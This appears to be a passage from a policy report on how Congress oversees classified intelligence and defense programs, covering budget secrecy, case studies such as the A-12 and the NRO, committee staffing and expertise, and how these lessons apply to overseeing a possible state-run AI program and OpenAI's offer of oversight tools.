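In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to take the decision to limit a briefing away from the president. Its bill would have repealed the Gang of Eight provision and let each intelligence committee write its own procedures. On July 8 the Obama White House warned that the president's advisers would recommend a veto. The Senate committee kept the existing structure but proposed tighter reporting rules. The House eventually accepted those rules, and Obama signed them into law in 2010.

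The law now requires written notice to the Gang of Eight of significant changes to a covert action, in addition to the written reasons and the 180-day review. When deciding whether a new undertaking is significant, the president must consider factors such as whether it involves a serious risk to life, costs a lot or needs broader authority for research and development. The research and development factor could help overseers notice when a technology goes beyond the plan they were first told about.

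But Congress made these changes only to the rules on covert action, so the 180-day review would probably not have applied to the NSA program. The stricter notice rules of 2022 would cover a similar program today only if the agency ran it as a controlled access program.

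## How well has Congress controlled black-budget programs?

Black-budget programs are those whose purpose or cost is classified. Congress has refused to fund a few of them, but more often it has learned of problems late, or one committee has tried to stop a program while another kept funding it. Most of these programs are known to more legislators than the NSA's secret surveillance was, and whole committees vote on them every year. Members who disliked the NSA's surveillance could not cut off its funding without asking colleagues to vote on something they knew nothing about.

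### How Congress votes secret money

Otis Pike could not find the CIA in the federal budget's index because Congress paid for it under other headings. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018) explains that in 1947 Congress put intelligence money in the State and Defense Departments' budgets to conceal it and protect it from cuts. Since 1952 all of it has gone through the defense bill. Much of this is "pass-through" money, which the Air Force requests and other agencies spend. Other secret programs appear under code names or dull titles. *Classified Funding In The FY 2010 Defense Budget Request* (2009), by the Washington defense think tank CSBA, lists "Link Plumeria", "Black Light" and "Special Update Program" among them.

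The actual budget figures are in classified annexes. Each year the agencies justify their requests to the intelligence committees in secret documents. The committees then write a public bill, which contains few figures, and an annex that explains their decisions program by program. A secret schedule sets each program's funding and staffing. According to the House committee's report on the *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1989*, the schedule is an integral part of the bill, so members who vote for the bill also vote for figures that most of them have not read.

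*Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (Maroni, 1989), a study for the Congressional Research Service, found that any member of Congress could see the intelligence annexes, but members' personal staff could not. The rules for the Pentagon's special access programs were tighter. Members outside the Armed Services Committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees generally got no access, and the Pentagon made the final decision on exceptions. Maroni found nobody on the committees' own staff who was cleared for every program.

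The intelligence committees authorize national intelligence programs, but the defense appropriations subcommittees are responsible for the second step, appropriation. In 2018, intelligence made up only about 11 percent of the budget those subcommittees handled. The law requires specific authorization for intelligence spending, but when the intelligence committees fail to pass a bill, the appropriators can declare in their own bill that the spending is authorized, as they did repeatedly in the late 2000s. An agency that fails to persuade one set of committees can therefore try to persuade the other.

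The 9/11 Commission recommended that appropriators give the intelligence committees their power over the intelligence budget. Its vice chairman, Lee Hamilton, said that "the budget is where you have power", and the appropriators did not want to give it up. In 2004 the Senate voted to create an appropriations subcommittee just for intelligence, but the existing defense subcommittee opposed it, and it was never created. In 2007 the House set up a joint panel of appropriators and intelligence committee members, which could not send a bill to the full Appropriations Committee, and abolished it four years later. The political scientist Amy Zegart attributes this weakness in oversight to legislators' own incentives.

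There is a case for keeping oversight divided between two sets of committees. One may catch what the other misses, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had shown the risks of letting a single committee dominate a subject. Many intelligence systems also serve the armed forces, so a separate intelligence budget could divide programs that belong together.

### What the public is told

The Constitution requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of all public money from time to time. William Richardson, a Pennsylvania taxpayer, sued to make the Treasury publish the CIA's spending. He argued that a 1949 law was unconstitutional in letting the agency account for some of its money with only a certificate from its director.

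In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Richardson had no standing to sue because he shared his grievance with every other taxpayer. The Court therefore never decided whether a secret budget satisfies the Constitution. Chief Justice Warren Burger acknowledged that perhaps nobody could bring such a case, which suggested to him that the Constitution had left the matter to Congress and ultimately to the voters. But voters would then be judging how well legislators controlled spending that was hidden from the public, which was what Richardson had complained about.

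Intelligence spending totals eventually became public. The House Appropriations Committee accidentally published intelligence figures in 1994. In 1997, after the Federation of American Scientists sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the CIA's director released that year's total, $26.6 billion. The Federation's *Intelligence Budget Data* traces the disclosures since then. A 2007 law requires the government to publish the total for the National Intelligence Program, which covers the CIA, the NSA and other national agencies. The Pentagon also publishes a total for the Military Intelligence Program, which supports the armed forces, though the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on intelligence budgets notes that no statute requires it to.

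| Budget year | National Intelligence Program | Military Intelligence Program |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $73.3 billion appropriated | $27.8 billion appropriated |
| 2026 | $81.9 billion requested | $30.9 billion appropriated |
| 2027 | $81.9 billion requested | $50.0 billion requested |

The 2025 national figure comes from ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025), and the 2027 request from ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The military appropriation for 2026 appears in Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026), which uses the Defense Department's secondary title. The department has requested $19 billion more for 2027, an increase of over 60 percent. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence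 Program Budget Request* describes the total as "aligned to strategic priorities of the Secretary of War" and gives no details, so outsiders cannot judge whether the increase is justified.

Estimates of all classified Pentagon spending are rougher. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on classified funding adds up the lines openly labeled "classified programs" in the Pentagon's 2025 request and gets $89.9 billion, or 10.6 percent of the total request. It warns that this sum may leave out other secret programs. The sum includes some intelligence spending, so adding it to the figures in the table would count that money twice.

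Part of the 2027 request points to a steep rise in classified spending. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) lists $58.7 billion for classified research, up from $37.2 billion in 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* puts classified requests for the Air Force and Space Force at $74.3 billion, up from $54.6 billion. It also reports $52.4 billion of pass-through money. The magazine's publisher, an association that lobbies for the Air Force, wants this money moved out of the service's budget because it makes the service look richer than it is. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed such a move in 2018, but Congress did not adopt it.

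CSBA estimated secret spending in the 2010 request at $35.8 billion, or 17 percent of the money the Pentagon wanted for developing and buying equipment. It based that figure on budget lines labeled as classified. Budgets before 2008 did not always label those lines, so for those years CSBA added up the programs listed under each heading, subtracted the result from the official total, and then added any programs with code names or uninformative titles. Both methods show roughly how much spending is secret but very little about what the money buys.

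### The A-12: good access, bad information

The A-12 was a stealthy attack plane for the Navy's aircraft carriers. In January 1988 the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a contract to develop it, with a target price of $4.4 billion and a ceiling of $4.8 billion. Although it was a special access program, Congress was better able to follow it than most such programs. A 1987 law required regular reports on its cost. By 1989 the Pentagon had agreed to share data on it with any member who asked, and the General Accounting Office (GAO) was already examining it.

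Congress still did not learn of the A-12's problems in time. On April 26, 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney testified that the plane would fly by early 1991 and that development would stay under the cost ceiling. Five weeks later, the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would be significantly delayed, that the plane would miss some of its specifications, and that the overrun would be larger than they could absorb, according to GAO's *Navy's A-12 Avenger* (1990).

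People inside the Pentagon had known of trouble well before then. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* reports that an analyst there had spotted a possible overrun about two years before the plane's cancellation. The Navy's program manager kept describing the A-12 as on track. Other officials who knew of problems were reluctant to press their superiors about them, and a report on the subject sat forgotten in the files. Cheney may well have believed his own testimony, so legislators could have asked him every sensible question and still come away reassured.

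In October 1990 Les Aspin, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, asked for an investigation of the A-12 aircraft program. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report on the Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) mentions his concern about the delays, the overruns, and the "markedly different losses" that the contractors were reporting. Companies with shareholders have to disclose large losses, so rules written for investors probably helped Aspin question a secret weapon program. But legislators could not depend on these disclosures. Representative John Dingell had found that some contractors on secret programs were not filing all the required financial reports.

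On December 31, 1990, GAO recommended that the Pentagon regularly give Congress updated costs for the A-12, the Navy's planned stealth attack plane. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled the plane a week later. By then Congress had appropriated about $6.7 billion and the Pentagon had spent about $3 billion, according to GAO's *Information on the A-12 Default Termination* (1991). The Navy demanded $1.35 billion back from the contractors, and the lawsuits lasted until 2014.

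### A headquarters and a hoard

The US government kept the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which buys and runs American spy satellites, secret until 1992. In August 1994 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee announced that the NRO was building a headquarters near Washington's Dulles airport for more than $300 million, and complained that nobody had told them the full cost. The building was already standing by then, with the aerospace company Rockwell as its cover.

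The CIA's director, James Woolsey, replied that the committee had received information about the project for years. Both sides were partly right, because the NRO had reported pieces of the cost but had not presented the building as one large new project with a price. A joint review by the CIA and the Pentagon found no intention to mislead Congress but faulted the NRO for ignoring normal budgeting practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy & Government Bulletin* raised the case that November in a discussion of how well Congress oversees secret programs even when it has been notified of them.

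In 1995 it emerged that the NRO had also built up more than $1 billion in unspent appropriations. Later estimates came to nearly $4 billion. Satellite programs often run late, so some leftover money was normal, but the NRO had kept asking for more without making clear how much it already had. In February 1996 the CIA's director, by then John Deutch, removed the NRO's two top officials. Congress took some of the money for other purposes.

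These were failures to do arithmetic that required no knowledge of satellites. Overseers can use the annual budget to ask what an agency wants next, but they can't easily find out what happened to last year's money without the agency's accounts. The NRO affair made it harder to argue that the budget process alone would keep overseers informed.

### Two satellite programs

Future Imagery Architecture was the NRO's plan for a new generation of photographic and radar satellites. Boeing won the contract in 1999, although it had never built a photographic spy satellite, and the government planned to spend about $5 billion in the first years. In May 2003 an expert panel advising the Pentagon reported that the program was badly underfunded and technically flawed, but Congress went on funding it. In September 2005 the Director of National Intelligence, John Negroponte, took the photographic satellites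 away from Boeing. By then cost estimates ran as high as $18 billion, according to Philip Taubman's 2007 investigation in the *New York Times*. The radar program continued, and its first satellite went into orbit in 2010.

The committees' dealings with the program remain largely classified, so it is hard to know how early they saw the problem. But the 2003 panel's conclusion was public, and more than two years passed before anyone acted decisively on it. Officials could argue that stopping would leave a gap in coverage, and few people outside the program could say how bad it would be.

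The second case is the clearest example of one set of committees overruling another. The NRO was developing a stealth satellite, designed to be hard for adversaries to detect. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted two years in a row to end it, with support from both parties, but the House and the appropriators kept it going. In December 2004 Jay Rockefeller and three other Democrats on the Senate committee refused to sign the compromise intelligence bill. Rockefeller told the Senate that an expensive program was unjustified and wasteful, without saying what it was. The *Washington Post* soon reported that he meant the stealth satellite, and that its expected cost had risen from about $5 billion to $9.5 billion.

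In this case the authorizers had access to the program and seem to have understood it well enough to reach a firm opinion, but they lacked power. They could not present facts and figures to the rest of the Senate, so their colleagues could not judge whether Rockefeller was right. Mike McConnell, Negroponte's successor, cancelled the satellite in 2007, after the extra years had cost a good deal of money. His decision lends some support to the committee's view, although he did not explain it publicly.

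Congress later tightened the rules. Since 2010, the executive branch has had to notify Congress of significant unforeseen cost increases in major intelligence purchases, much as it already had to for ordinary weapons.

### Timber Wind

Timber Wind was a rocket engine that would use a nuclear reactor to heat hydrogen. The Pentagon's missile defense organization began developing it as a special access program in 1987 and had spent roughly $140 million on it by 1991. In April of that year, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists made it public, using documents leaked to him. The documents described a possible test flight around Antarctica, and an official analysis estimated a 1 in 2,325 chance that the reactor would crash in New Zealand.

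Because of Timber Wind's special secrecy, only legislators on the defense committees were entitled to hear about it, and nothing on the public record suggests that they challenged it. In December 1992 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the missile defense organization had not adequately justified this secrecy and had kept hiding its connection with the technology for reasons unrelated to national security. By then the Air Force had taken over the work as an open program, which ended in 1994.

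The project cost little by Pentagon standards, but the case matters because classification had prevented outside criticism. Scientists, environmental groups and foreign governments would have immediately attacked a plan to fly a reactor through the atmosphere, and committees normally rely on such critics to alert them to problems.

### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness moved from public view into the classified budget. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, set up an office in January 2002 to develop tools for finding terrorists before they struck. The office planned to search records of travel, purchases, communications and much else for suspicious patterns. Some projects translated foreign languages or helped analysts work together, and another was to combine the tools in a single working system. DARPA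 wanted $20 million for that system in 2004. John Poindexter, who had been President Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, directed the office.

The program was unclassified, and DARPA described it on a website. In November 2002 newspaper columnists and civil liberties groups noticed it and warned of a government file on every American. Poindexter's history and the office's emblem, an eye on top of a pyramid looking at the globe, added to their concern.

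In February 2003, Congress quickly adopted an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon that would cut off the program's funding unless the administration explained it in a report within 90 days. The amendment also barred using the system on Americans without further approval from Congress. DARPA delivered the report in May and renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness, but few people changed their minds about it. In July, just after the Senate had voted to block all funding, senators revealed that Poindexter's office was also planning an online market where traders could bet on events such as assassinations. Poindexter resigned in August. On September 30, President Bush signed a defense appropriations act that banned spending on the program, and the lawmakers who negotiated the act closed the office.

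But the same section of the act made an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence" described in the classified annex. Agencies could use these tools only for military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. In February 2006 Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the program's most important pieces had moved to a research group at the NSA's headquarters. The prototype of the combined system had been renamed "Basketball", and a project to help analysts anticipate attacks had been renamed "Topsail".

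Critics saw this as a trick on the public, which believed that Congress had killed the program. Congress at least acted knowingly. The exception was in the published law, any legislator could see that an annex existed, and the limits on using the tools against Americans answered the main objection. Some of the research may also have been worth keeping. But after September 2003 outsiders could no longer check whether anyone was observing those limits, and the people who had forced the issue were relying on a few committees to oversee the remaining work.

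### Did secrecy make these programs worse?

This list is unfair to secret programs because people outside the government mostly hear about the ones that went wrong. The F-117 stealth fighter first flew in 1981, less than three years after the Air Force ordered its development, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 1988. Many specialists regard it as a model of how to build an aircraft quickly, with a small team and few outside demands.

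Unclassified programs also run far over budget. A 2006 RAND Corporation study of completed weapons programs found that costs grew by an average of 46 percent from the start of full development, after adjusting for inflation and changes in the number bought. While Future Imagery Architecture was failing, the price of a publicly acknowledged set of missile-warning satellites rose from about $4 billion to more than $10 billion. The 2003 panel examined both programs and found many of the same faults, including unrealistic early estimates. Officials have also protected unclassified programs from bad news, as they did the A-12.

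A good test would compare secret and open programs of similar size and difficulty, but the data on the secret ones are classified. In 1989 Maroni reviewed claims that black programs finished early and under budget, and opposing claims that they were run worse than other programs, and could not verify either from unclassified evidence. Greater secrecy did not seem to guarantee good management or to encourage waste. A presidential commission under the industrialist David Packard had generally praised the management of special access programs but acknowledged that not all of them were well run. Some committee staff told Maroni that they examined secret programs more closely than open ones, because the few people with access gave them so much attention.

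The evidence that secrecy weakened routine checks is firmer. In 1987 the Defense Investigative Service, which inspected contractors' security, reviewed 101 special access programs at 607 sites. According to the House Armed Services Committee, it found that a quarter of the contractors' operations had never received an inspection and another quarter had received only one. The committee also reported that a "significant number" of programs were illegitimate or unknown to the people supposed to police them. A Pentagon official called that claim completely wrong. GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1989) found improvement, with more organizations reviewing the programs. Some of these organizations still had trouble getting access promptly, and the Air Force and Navy were not fully complying with reporting rules.

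Secrecy probably did not cause most of the overruns, but it made them harder to discover and slower to correct. In 1986, Aspin and his committee's senior Republican, William Dickinson, argued that much of the secrecy was unnecessary and that the Pentagon could declassify 70 percent of the money under special access controls without harming security. The Pentagon replied that an adversary might learn even from a budget total which technologies were working. That concern was reasonable for a program nobody knew about, but it was a weak argument for hiding the budget of a bomber that newspapers had been discussing for years.

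The B-2 bomber offers the closest thing to a before-and-after test of cost disclosure. By the House Armed Services Committee's count, secret spending grew eightfold between 1981 and 1986, and Aspin said the B-2 and a new cruise missile accounted for much of the increase. Congress paid with little public argument during those years. In 1987 it declared that publishing the B-2's cost would do no harm. The Air Force released an estimate of $516 million per aircraft in December 1988 and raised it six months later to $532 million, or about $70 billion for the planned 132 aircraft.

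Congress began fighting openly over the B-2 as soon as its price became public. Cheney cut the plan to 75 aircraft in April 1990, and that year the House voted to stop at 15. In January 1992 President Bush settled on 20, and the Air Force eventually got 21. The collapse of the Soviet Union, whose air defenses the B-2 was meant to penetrate, probably had as much to do with the cuts as the price did. But most members of Congress could not have debated the purchase while the price was secret, and by the time the debate began, the Air Force had spent more than $20 billion. Much of that had gone into designing the plane and preparing to build it, so total cost fell by a smaller proportion than the order did, and the 21 bombers cost about $2 billion each.

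## Do overseers have the technical knowledge they need?

Few members of Congress take office with any knowledge of secret technology. The intelligence committees have small staffs, and many of their staffers used to work for the agencies they now oversee. Even the legislators who knew the B-2's price while it was secret relied mostly on the Air Force to tell them whether the bomber would work. Senator Jay Rockefeller, who said he was not a technician, also had trouble evaluating the NSA's surveillance program.

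### Who joins the committees, and why

Amy Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011), argued that Congress deserved much of the blame for poor oversight. She interviewed more than eighty current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, and nearly all thought oversight was bad and getting worse. Legislators and their staff cared most about whether agencies obeyed the law, while intelligence officials wanted Congress to explain the value of their work to the public.

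Only two of the 535 members of Congress at the time had ever worked for an intelligence agency, while a third or more of the members of the armed services committees typically had military experience. A committee staff member told Zegart that veterans at least know the ranks, which gives them somewhere to start asking questions. Bob Graham, the former Senate Intelligence chairman, said that learning the basics usually took up half of a senator's eight years on the committee. Another staff member estimated that fewer than half the members came in to read the classified documents, which they could do only in a secure room.

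Several former CIA employees have won seats in Congress, including Will Hurd, Abigail Spanberger and Elissa Slotkin. A few members also have technical training, such as Bill Foster, a physicist, and Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI. But party leaders choose who sits on the intelligence committees, and they don't have to pick anyone with a technical background.

Zegart's explanation is that voters do not reward this work. A senator from Iowa has to learn about farming, because Iowa's farmers are organized, supply information for free and notice how the senator votes. Spy satellites have no comparable constituency. Their manufacturers cannot lobby for them openly, and members can say little to constituents about their committee work. Of about 25,000 national interest groups listed in 2008, only 4 percent dealt with foreign policy of any kind. Michael Hayden, who had by then led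 both the NSA and the CIA, told Zegart that nobody gets "a bridge built or a road paved" by serving on an intelligence committee. Powerful members have increasingly stayed away. In 1987, 73 percent of the Senate Intelligence Committee's members also held a leadership post or another influential position, such as a seat on the Appropriations Committee. By 2007, only 33 percent did.

*Eyes on Spies*, Opinio Juris' review of Zegart's book on the subject, contrasts her argument with the more optimistic view of many political scientists that Congress generally does about the right amount of oversight. That view relies partly on "fire alarm" oversight, which rarely works for secret programs.

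The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy does not fit this theory well, since some of its members spent decades learning a secret and highly technical subject. But atomic energy brought laboratories, reactors and jobs to particular states, and the committee had unusual power over all three. Overseeing a state AI program might attract members for similar reasons. Many voters already have opinions about AI, and data centers bring money and complaints to the districts that host them. A member who joined because of a local data center would have reason to learn the subject, but also to protect the program.

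### What a count of hearings can show

Zegart also tried to measure the committees' effort by counting the hearings that fifteen House and Senate committees held in 1985, 1990, 1995, 2000 and 2005. The intelligence committees ranked at the bottom in every year but one. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, including closed ones, while Energy and Commerce held 77 and Foreign Affairs held 104. Between 1985 and 2005 the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 118 for Foreign Relations.

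These numbers are a poor measure of quality. An intelligence committee's main product is one annual bill, whose classified annex covers many programs, so a low count of bills means little. Closed hearings can also be more businesslike than public ones, because nobody is performing for the cameras. The House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Scott, LaHood, Crenshaw Brief on FY26 Budget Posture Hearings* (2025) lists closed sessions at which the leaders of the NSA, the NRO, the FBI and several other organizations had to justify their budget requests. A session on a satellite costing billions counts the same as a public hearing on a minor treaty. Zegart acknowledges that the count also misses staff phone calls and emails, and operations that officials never propose because they would not want to explain them to a committee.

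A hearing does not guarantee that anyone learns anything. The session at which Dick Cheney gave mistaken testimony about the A-12 would have counted as a hearing. But a very low number of hearings still suggests weak oversight. The Senate's CIA subcommittee did not meet at all in 1971, so it cannot have overseen much. The House committee held 23 hearings in 2005, fewer than two for each agency it covered, and it needed very good staff to make up for having so few.

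### Term limits

The Senate dropped its eight-year limit on intelligence committee service after the 9/11 Commission's report. The House let most members serve on its committee in only four of any six successive two-year Congresses, but exempted the chair and the senior minority member, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Select Committee on Intelligence*. The House's *H. Res. 5* (2025) kept the previous Congress's rules with some amendments, so the limit probably still applies, although the House can waive it.

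The effect on experience was large. Between 1975 and 2008, only 5 percent of the House Intelligence Committee's members served for ten years or more, compared with 32 percent on House Armed Services. In the Congress that began in 1993, eleven of the committee's nineteen members were new.

Congress had good reason to fear that long-serving members of the intelligence committees would grow too close to the agencies, as members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had. Zegart doubts that this fear explains why the committees' term limits lasted, because Congress never imposed such limits on the armed services committees. She thinks members like the limits because they can soon move to a committee that does more for their districts. Hayden, a former agency head, called the limits "stupid". His criticism carries weight because he might have preferred ignorant overseers, though he might also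 have found familiar ones easier to deal with.

### A small staff with few clearances

Committee staff do most of the detailed work, and the intelligence committees have fewer staff than comparable committees. The House staff counts come from *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023), and the Senate counts come from *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023). The budgets in the table come from the House of Representatives' *H. Res. 198* and cover both years.

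| Committee | House staff, 2023 | Senate staff, 2022 | House budget, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 35 | 42 | $18.6 million |
| Armed Services | 56 | 52 | $26.0 million |
| Foreign Affairs (House) or Foreign Relations (Senate) | 71 | 105 | $22.7 million |

The staff numbers are approximate because they come from telephone directories. The House Intelligence Committee had 24 staff in 2015 and 42 in 2019. The Senate committee has about 40, roughly the number Zegart found for 1977, although intelligence spending has nearly quadrupled since 1997 alone, before adjusting for inflation. The House committee spends less than $1 for every $10,000 that Congress appropriates for intelligence. The old atomic energy committee had only about 20 staff, but it oversaw one main agency, while the intelligence committees oversee 18 organizations.

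Neither committee publishes how many of its staff have technical training. At a House of Representatives hearing in February 2025, James Himes, the House committee's senior Democrat, asked for money to hire people with technical backgrounds, whom private companies also want. The chairman, Rick Crawford, said the committee was recruiting several people who had worked in the kinds of programs it oversees. He and Himes requested $19.2 million for two years and got slightly less.

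Members' own aides could help, but most cannot see the classified material. Much of the committees' work involves sensitive compartmented information (SCI), a category that protects intelligence sources and methods. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), each representative may have two aides with clearances, but neither may have access to SCI. The rule also covers aides shared with a committee. Senators may also have two cleared aides, or three if they sit on certain committees, such as Armed Services. Roll Call reports that one aide in each Senate office can qualify for SCI access.

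Representatives have complained for years about the lack of cleared personal aides. The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Pushes for Staff Access to Classified Information* (2016) describes a request from eight members of the House Intelligence Committee for $125,000 to get their personal aides cleared. POGO, a government watchdog group, reported in *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* that most members of Congress still had no aide with SCI access in 2020. AGI, a group that proposes reforms to Congress, again asks for one such aide per representative in its *FY2027 Legislative Branch Appropriations Proposals* (2026). Every extra clearance adds some risk of a leak, and congressional aides change jobs often, but 435 more clearances would barely add to the more than one million Top Secret clearances already held in the executive branch and by its contractors.

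### Hiring from the agencies

The intelligence committees get much of their expertise from the agencies they oversee. *Spooks on the Hill* (Johnson and Wieder, 2017) traced the careers of people who had worked for the committees since 2001. More than a third had previously worked in intelligence, most of them at the CIA. The true share is probably higher, because the two reporters relied on sources such as LinkedIn and could not establish the backgrounds of dozens of others. Former staff members guessed that the share was between half and three-quarters, and one former staff director said nearly everyone under him had worked in intelligence.

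The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress*, a 2019 essay by a former deputy staff director of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argues that expert staff made oversight work. When David Boren and William Cohen led the committee in the late 1980s, they chose staff for expertise rather than political loyalty, and most came from the agencies. About thirty people had to monitor organizations with tens of thousands of employees, so they needed officials to cooperate, and officials respected people who knew the work. The essay says the committee declined after Boren and Cohen's tenure, when later chairmen began hiring for loyalty. It also claims that Boren's staff would probably have uncovered the September 11 plot, but this can't be tested, and it favors the committee the author worked for.

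Crawford made a more modest case at the 2025 House of Representatives hearing. He said it can take several years to become an expert on a complex secret program, so the committee looks for people who have already worked on one.

Committee staff who used to work for the agencies may go easy on them. Mieke Eoyang, who worked for the House committee from 2007 to 2010 and had no agency background, told Johnson and Wieder that she worried about colleagues who had favorite programs and contractors. Some later went back to work for the agencies. Another former staff member said that agencies treated visiting staff like "royalty". Fred Fleitz, a former CIA analyst, recalled that a CIA official pressed him in 2009 to go along with the agency's analysis of Iran's nuclear program, several years after he had left the agency. Fleitz still thought that the system generally worked, and that its main problem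 was too few staff. In his time, two people monitored the whole CIA budget.

Former insiders are probably most useful for finding faults in how an agency runs a program, and least useful for asking whether the program should exist. A committee can reduce the risk of relying on them by also hiring outsiders and by making staff wait before they return to an agency. Finding qualified outsiders would be harder with a nationalized AI program. Today a committee could hire someone from one AI company to examine another's work. If the state merged the companies, almost everyone with recent experience of frontier AI would be a current or former employee of the program under review.

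### Twenty questions

Technical knowledge matters partly because officials may answer only the exact question a member asks. Eoyang compared this to "a game of 20 questions", as Peter Hoekstra had in 2006. An official might reply that the agency doesn't do something "under that authority", which can be true even if the agency does it under another one. To follow up, the member has to know what the other authorities are.

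A legislator might ask whether an agency has deployed an AI model that can break into foreign networks by itself. The official could honestly say no if the model was still in testing, or if a person had to approve the start of each attack. A specialist would ask what the agency's most capable model had done in tests, what tools it had and how long testers let it run, because a model can look much weaker when they give it little time or few tools.

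In theory, the agencies' duty to keep the committees fully and currently informed should spare members this guessing. But Zegart thinks that even if the executive branch briefed Congress immediately and fully on everything, oversight would probably not improve much, because briefings are only as good as the questions members ask. This may go too far. Harman could have asked officials good questions about the NSA's surveillance if she had felt free to get the legal advice she wanted. Good questions also have limits, because officials can be wrong about their own programs. To catch such mistakes, a committee needs people who can understand a program's test results and cost data.

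### Advice from outside

Himes said at the 2025 hearing that other committees can turn to outside experts and journalists, but his rarely can. Congress once had its own agency for technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 under a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. One of the office's best-known papers assessed President Reagan's partly secret plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, wrote the unclassified paper in 1984, drawing on classified studies. He concluded that a near-perfect defense was so unlikely that the country should not base its policy on one. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office had outside experts review it and then stood by it.

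A new Republican majority in Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, saving about $22 million a year. Critics had called the office slow, and its major reports often took more than a year, which would be a serious weakness when assessing AI. Some Republicans also thought it was biased against their policies. House Democrats tried to restore its funding in 2019 and failed.

The Government Accountability Office has taken over some of this work. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which has since grown to more than 100 people and published several studies of AI. Whether that team could examine a secret AI program would depend on which agency ran it. GAO can usually audit the Pentagon and the Energy Department, as it did with the A-12, but intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits. Around 2008, a thousand GAO employees had Top Secret clearances, but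 only 73 had access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Zegart blames the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department for keeping GAO out, while Johnson and Wieder report that the intelligence committees themselves decided to exclude it. Both could be right, since an agency can more easily refuse an auditor when the committees do not object. After Congress passed a law on GAO's access in 2010, the Director of National Intelligence told agencies to cooperate with GAO generally, but let them withhold material on core work such as collecting and analyzing intelligence.

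In the late 1990s the Senate Intelligence Committee brought in experts without hiring them by recruiting a Technical Advisory Group of scientists and technology specialists, who could study the agencies' secret work and report back. In 1998 the group examined the NSA and warned that it was falling behind as the world's communications moved to fiber-optic cables, mobile phones and strong encryption. The committee used the findings to press for modernization. In January 2000 the NSA's main computer network failed for about three days, which suggests that the advisers were right to worry about its technology.

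This is good evidence that a committee can get independent technical judgment about a secret agency. But the advisers could help only with programs the committee was free to show them, so they were no use to Rockefeller in 2003, when he believed he could not consult even his own staff. They also worked part-time and at the committee's invitation, unlike the technical specialists on the permanent staff of some European review bodies.

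### AI expertise and OpenAI's offer

The committees now treat AI as a priority. In July, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) announced its annual intelligence bill and quoted Crawford on its "particularly strong focus on the global AI race". There is much less public evidence that Congress has the specialists this work requires. TechCongress, a nonprofit program, has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, but they usually stay for about a year, hardly long enough to get a clearance and learn a secret program. In 2025 the government's main AI testing center was part of the Commerce Department, so its experts worked for the president, not Congress.

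On August 18, 2026, OpenAI promised oversight bodies in democratic governments $5 million in training, technical support and credits for using its products (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). For comparison, that is more than half of the House Intelligence Committee's annual budget. OpenAI also plans to test tools for reviewing decisions officials made with the help of AI. Reviewers could see what information went into the AI system, what came out and which other software it used.

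OpenAI argues that small teams using "paper-era methods" cannot review systems that work at machine speed. This is plausible, because if a model sorted millions of intercepted messages and flagged people for closer attention, a committee's staff could check only a tiny fraction of its choices by hand.

OpenAI also sells AI to the government, so it would be training people to examine how agencies use its own products. Its trainers might fail to notice weaknesses that a rival would point out. If reviewers used one OpenAI model to check the work of another, they could miss errors that both models tend to make. By the time the credits run out, a committee might have built its work around the company's tools and might find it awkward to stop using them or to vote for a law that the company opposed.

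Under the safeguards OpenAI has stated, authorized agencies and oversight bodies, not AI, would decide whether the government had acted lawfully. Participating institutions would control the evidence, outputs and findings, which only authorized officials could see. The tools would work with other companies' models "where feasible". The company also says it will consult civil society groups and technical experts, and that it should not itself oversee the government.

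If OpenAI keeps these promises, it would not be able to see or edit what a committee found. But the promises do not ensure that the tools search for the right things. A committee would need experts independent of OpenAI to test the tools on cases where the committee already knew the answer.

Nationalization would make the conflict of interest worse. If the government took over OpenAI, the committee's tools would come from the program it was trying to check. Legislators would be in nearly the same position as the seven leaders in 1944, who learned about the bomb from the people in charge of building it. They could still get a second opinion from a private rival or a university, if one had comparable knowledge and the program's secrecy rules allowed outside experts in.

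## When has oversight in secret changed or stopped a program?

The Senate Intelligence Committee has made presidents change covert actions by objecting in private. It is harder to document cases where a committee stopped one, partly because a plan cancelled in secret usually stays classified. Most of the known cases involve covert action, where members can object on political grounds without mastering technical detail.

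### Objections that worked

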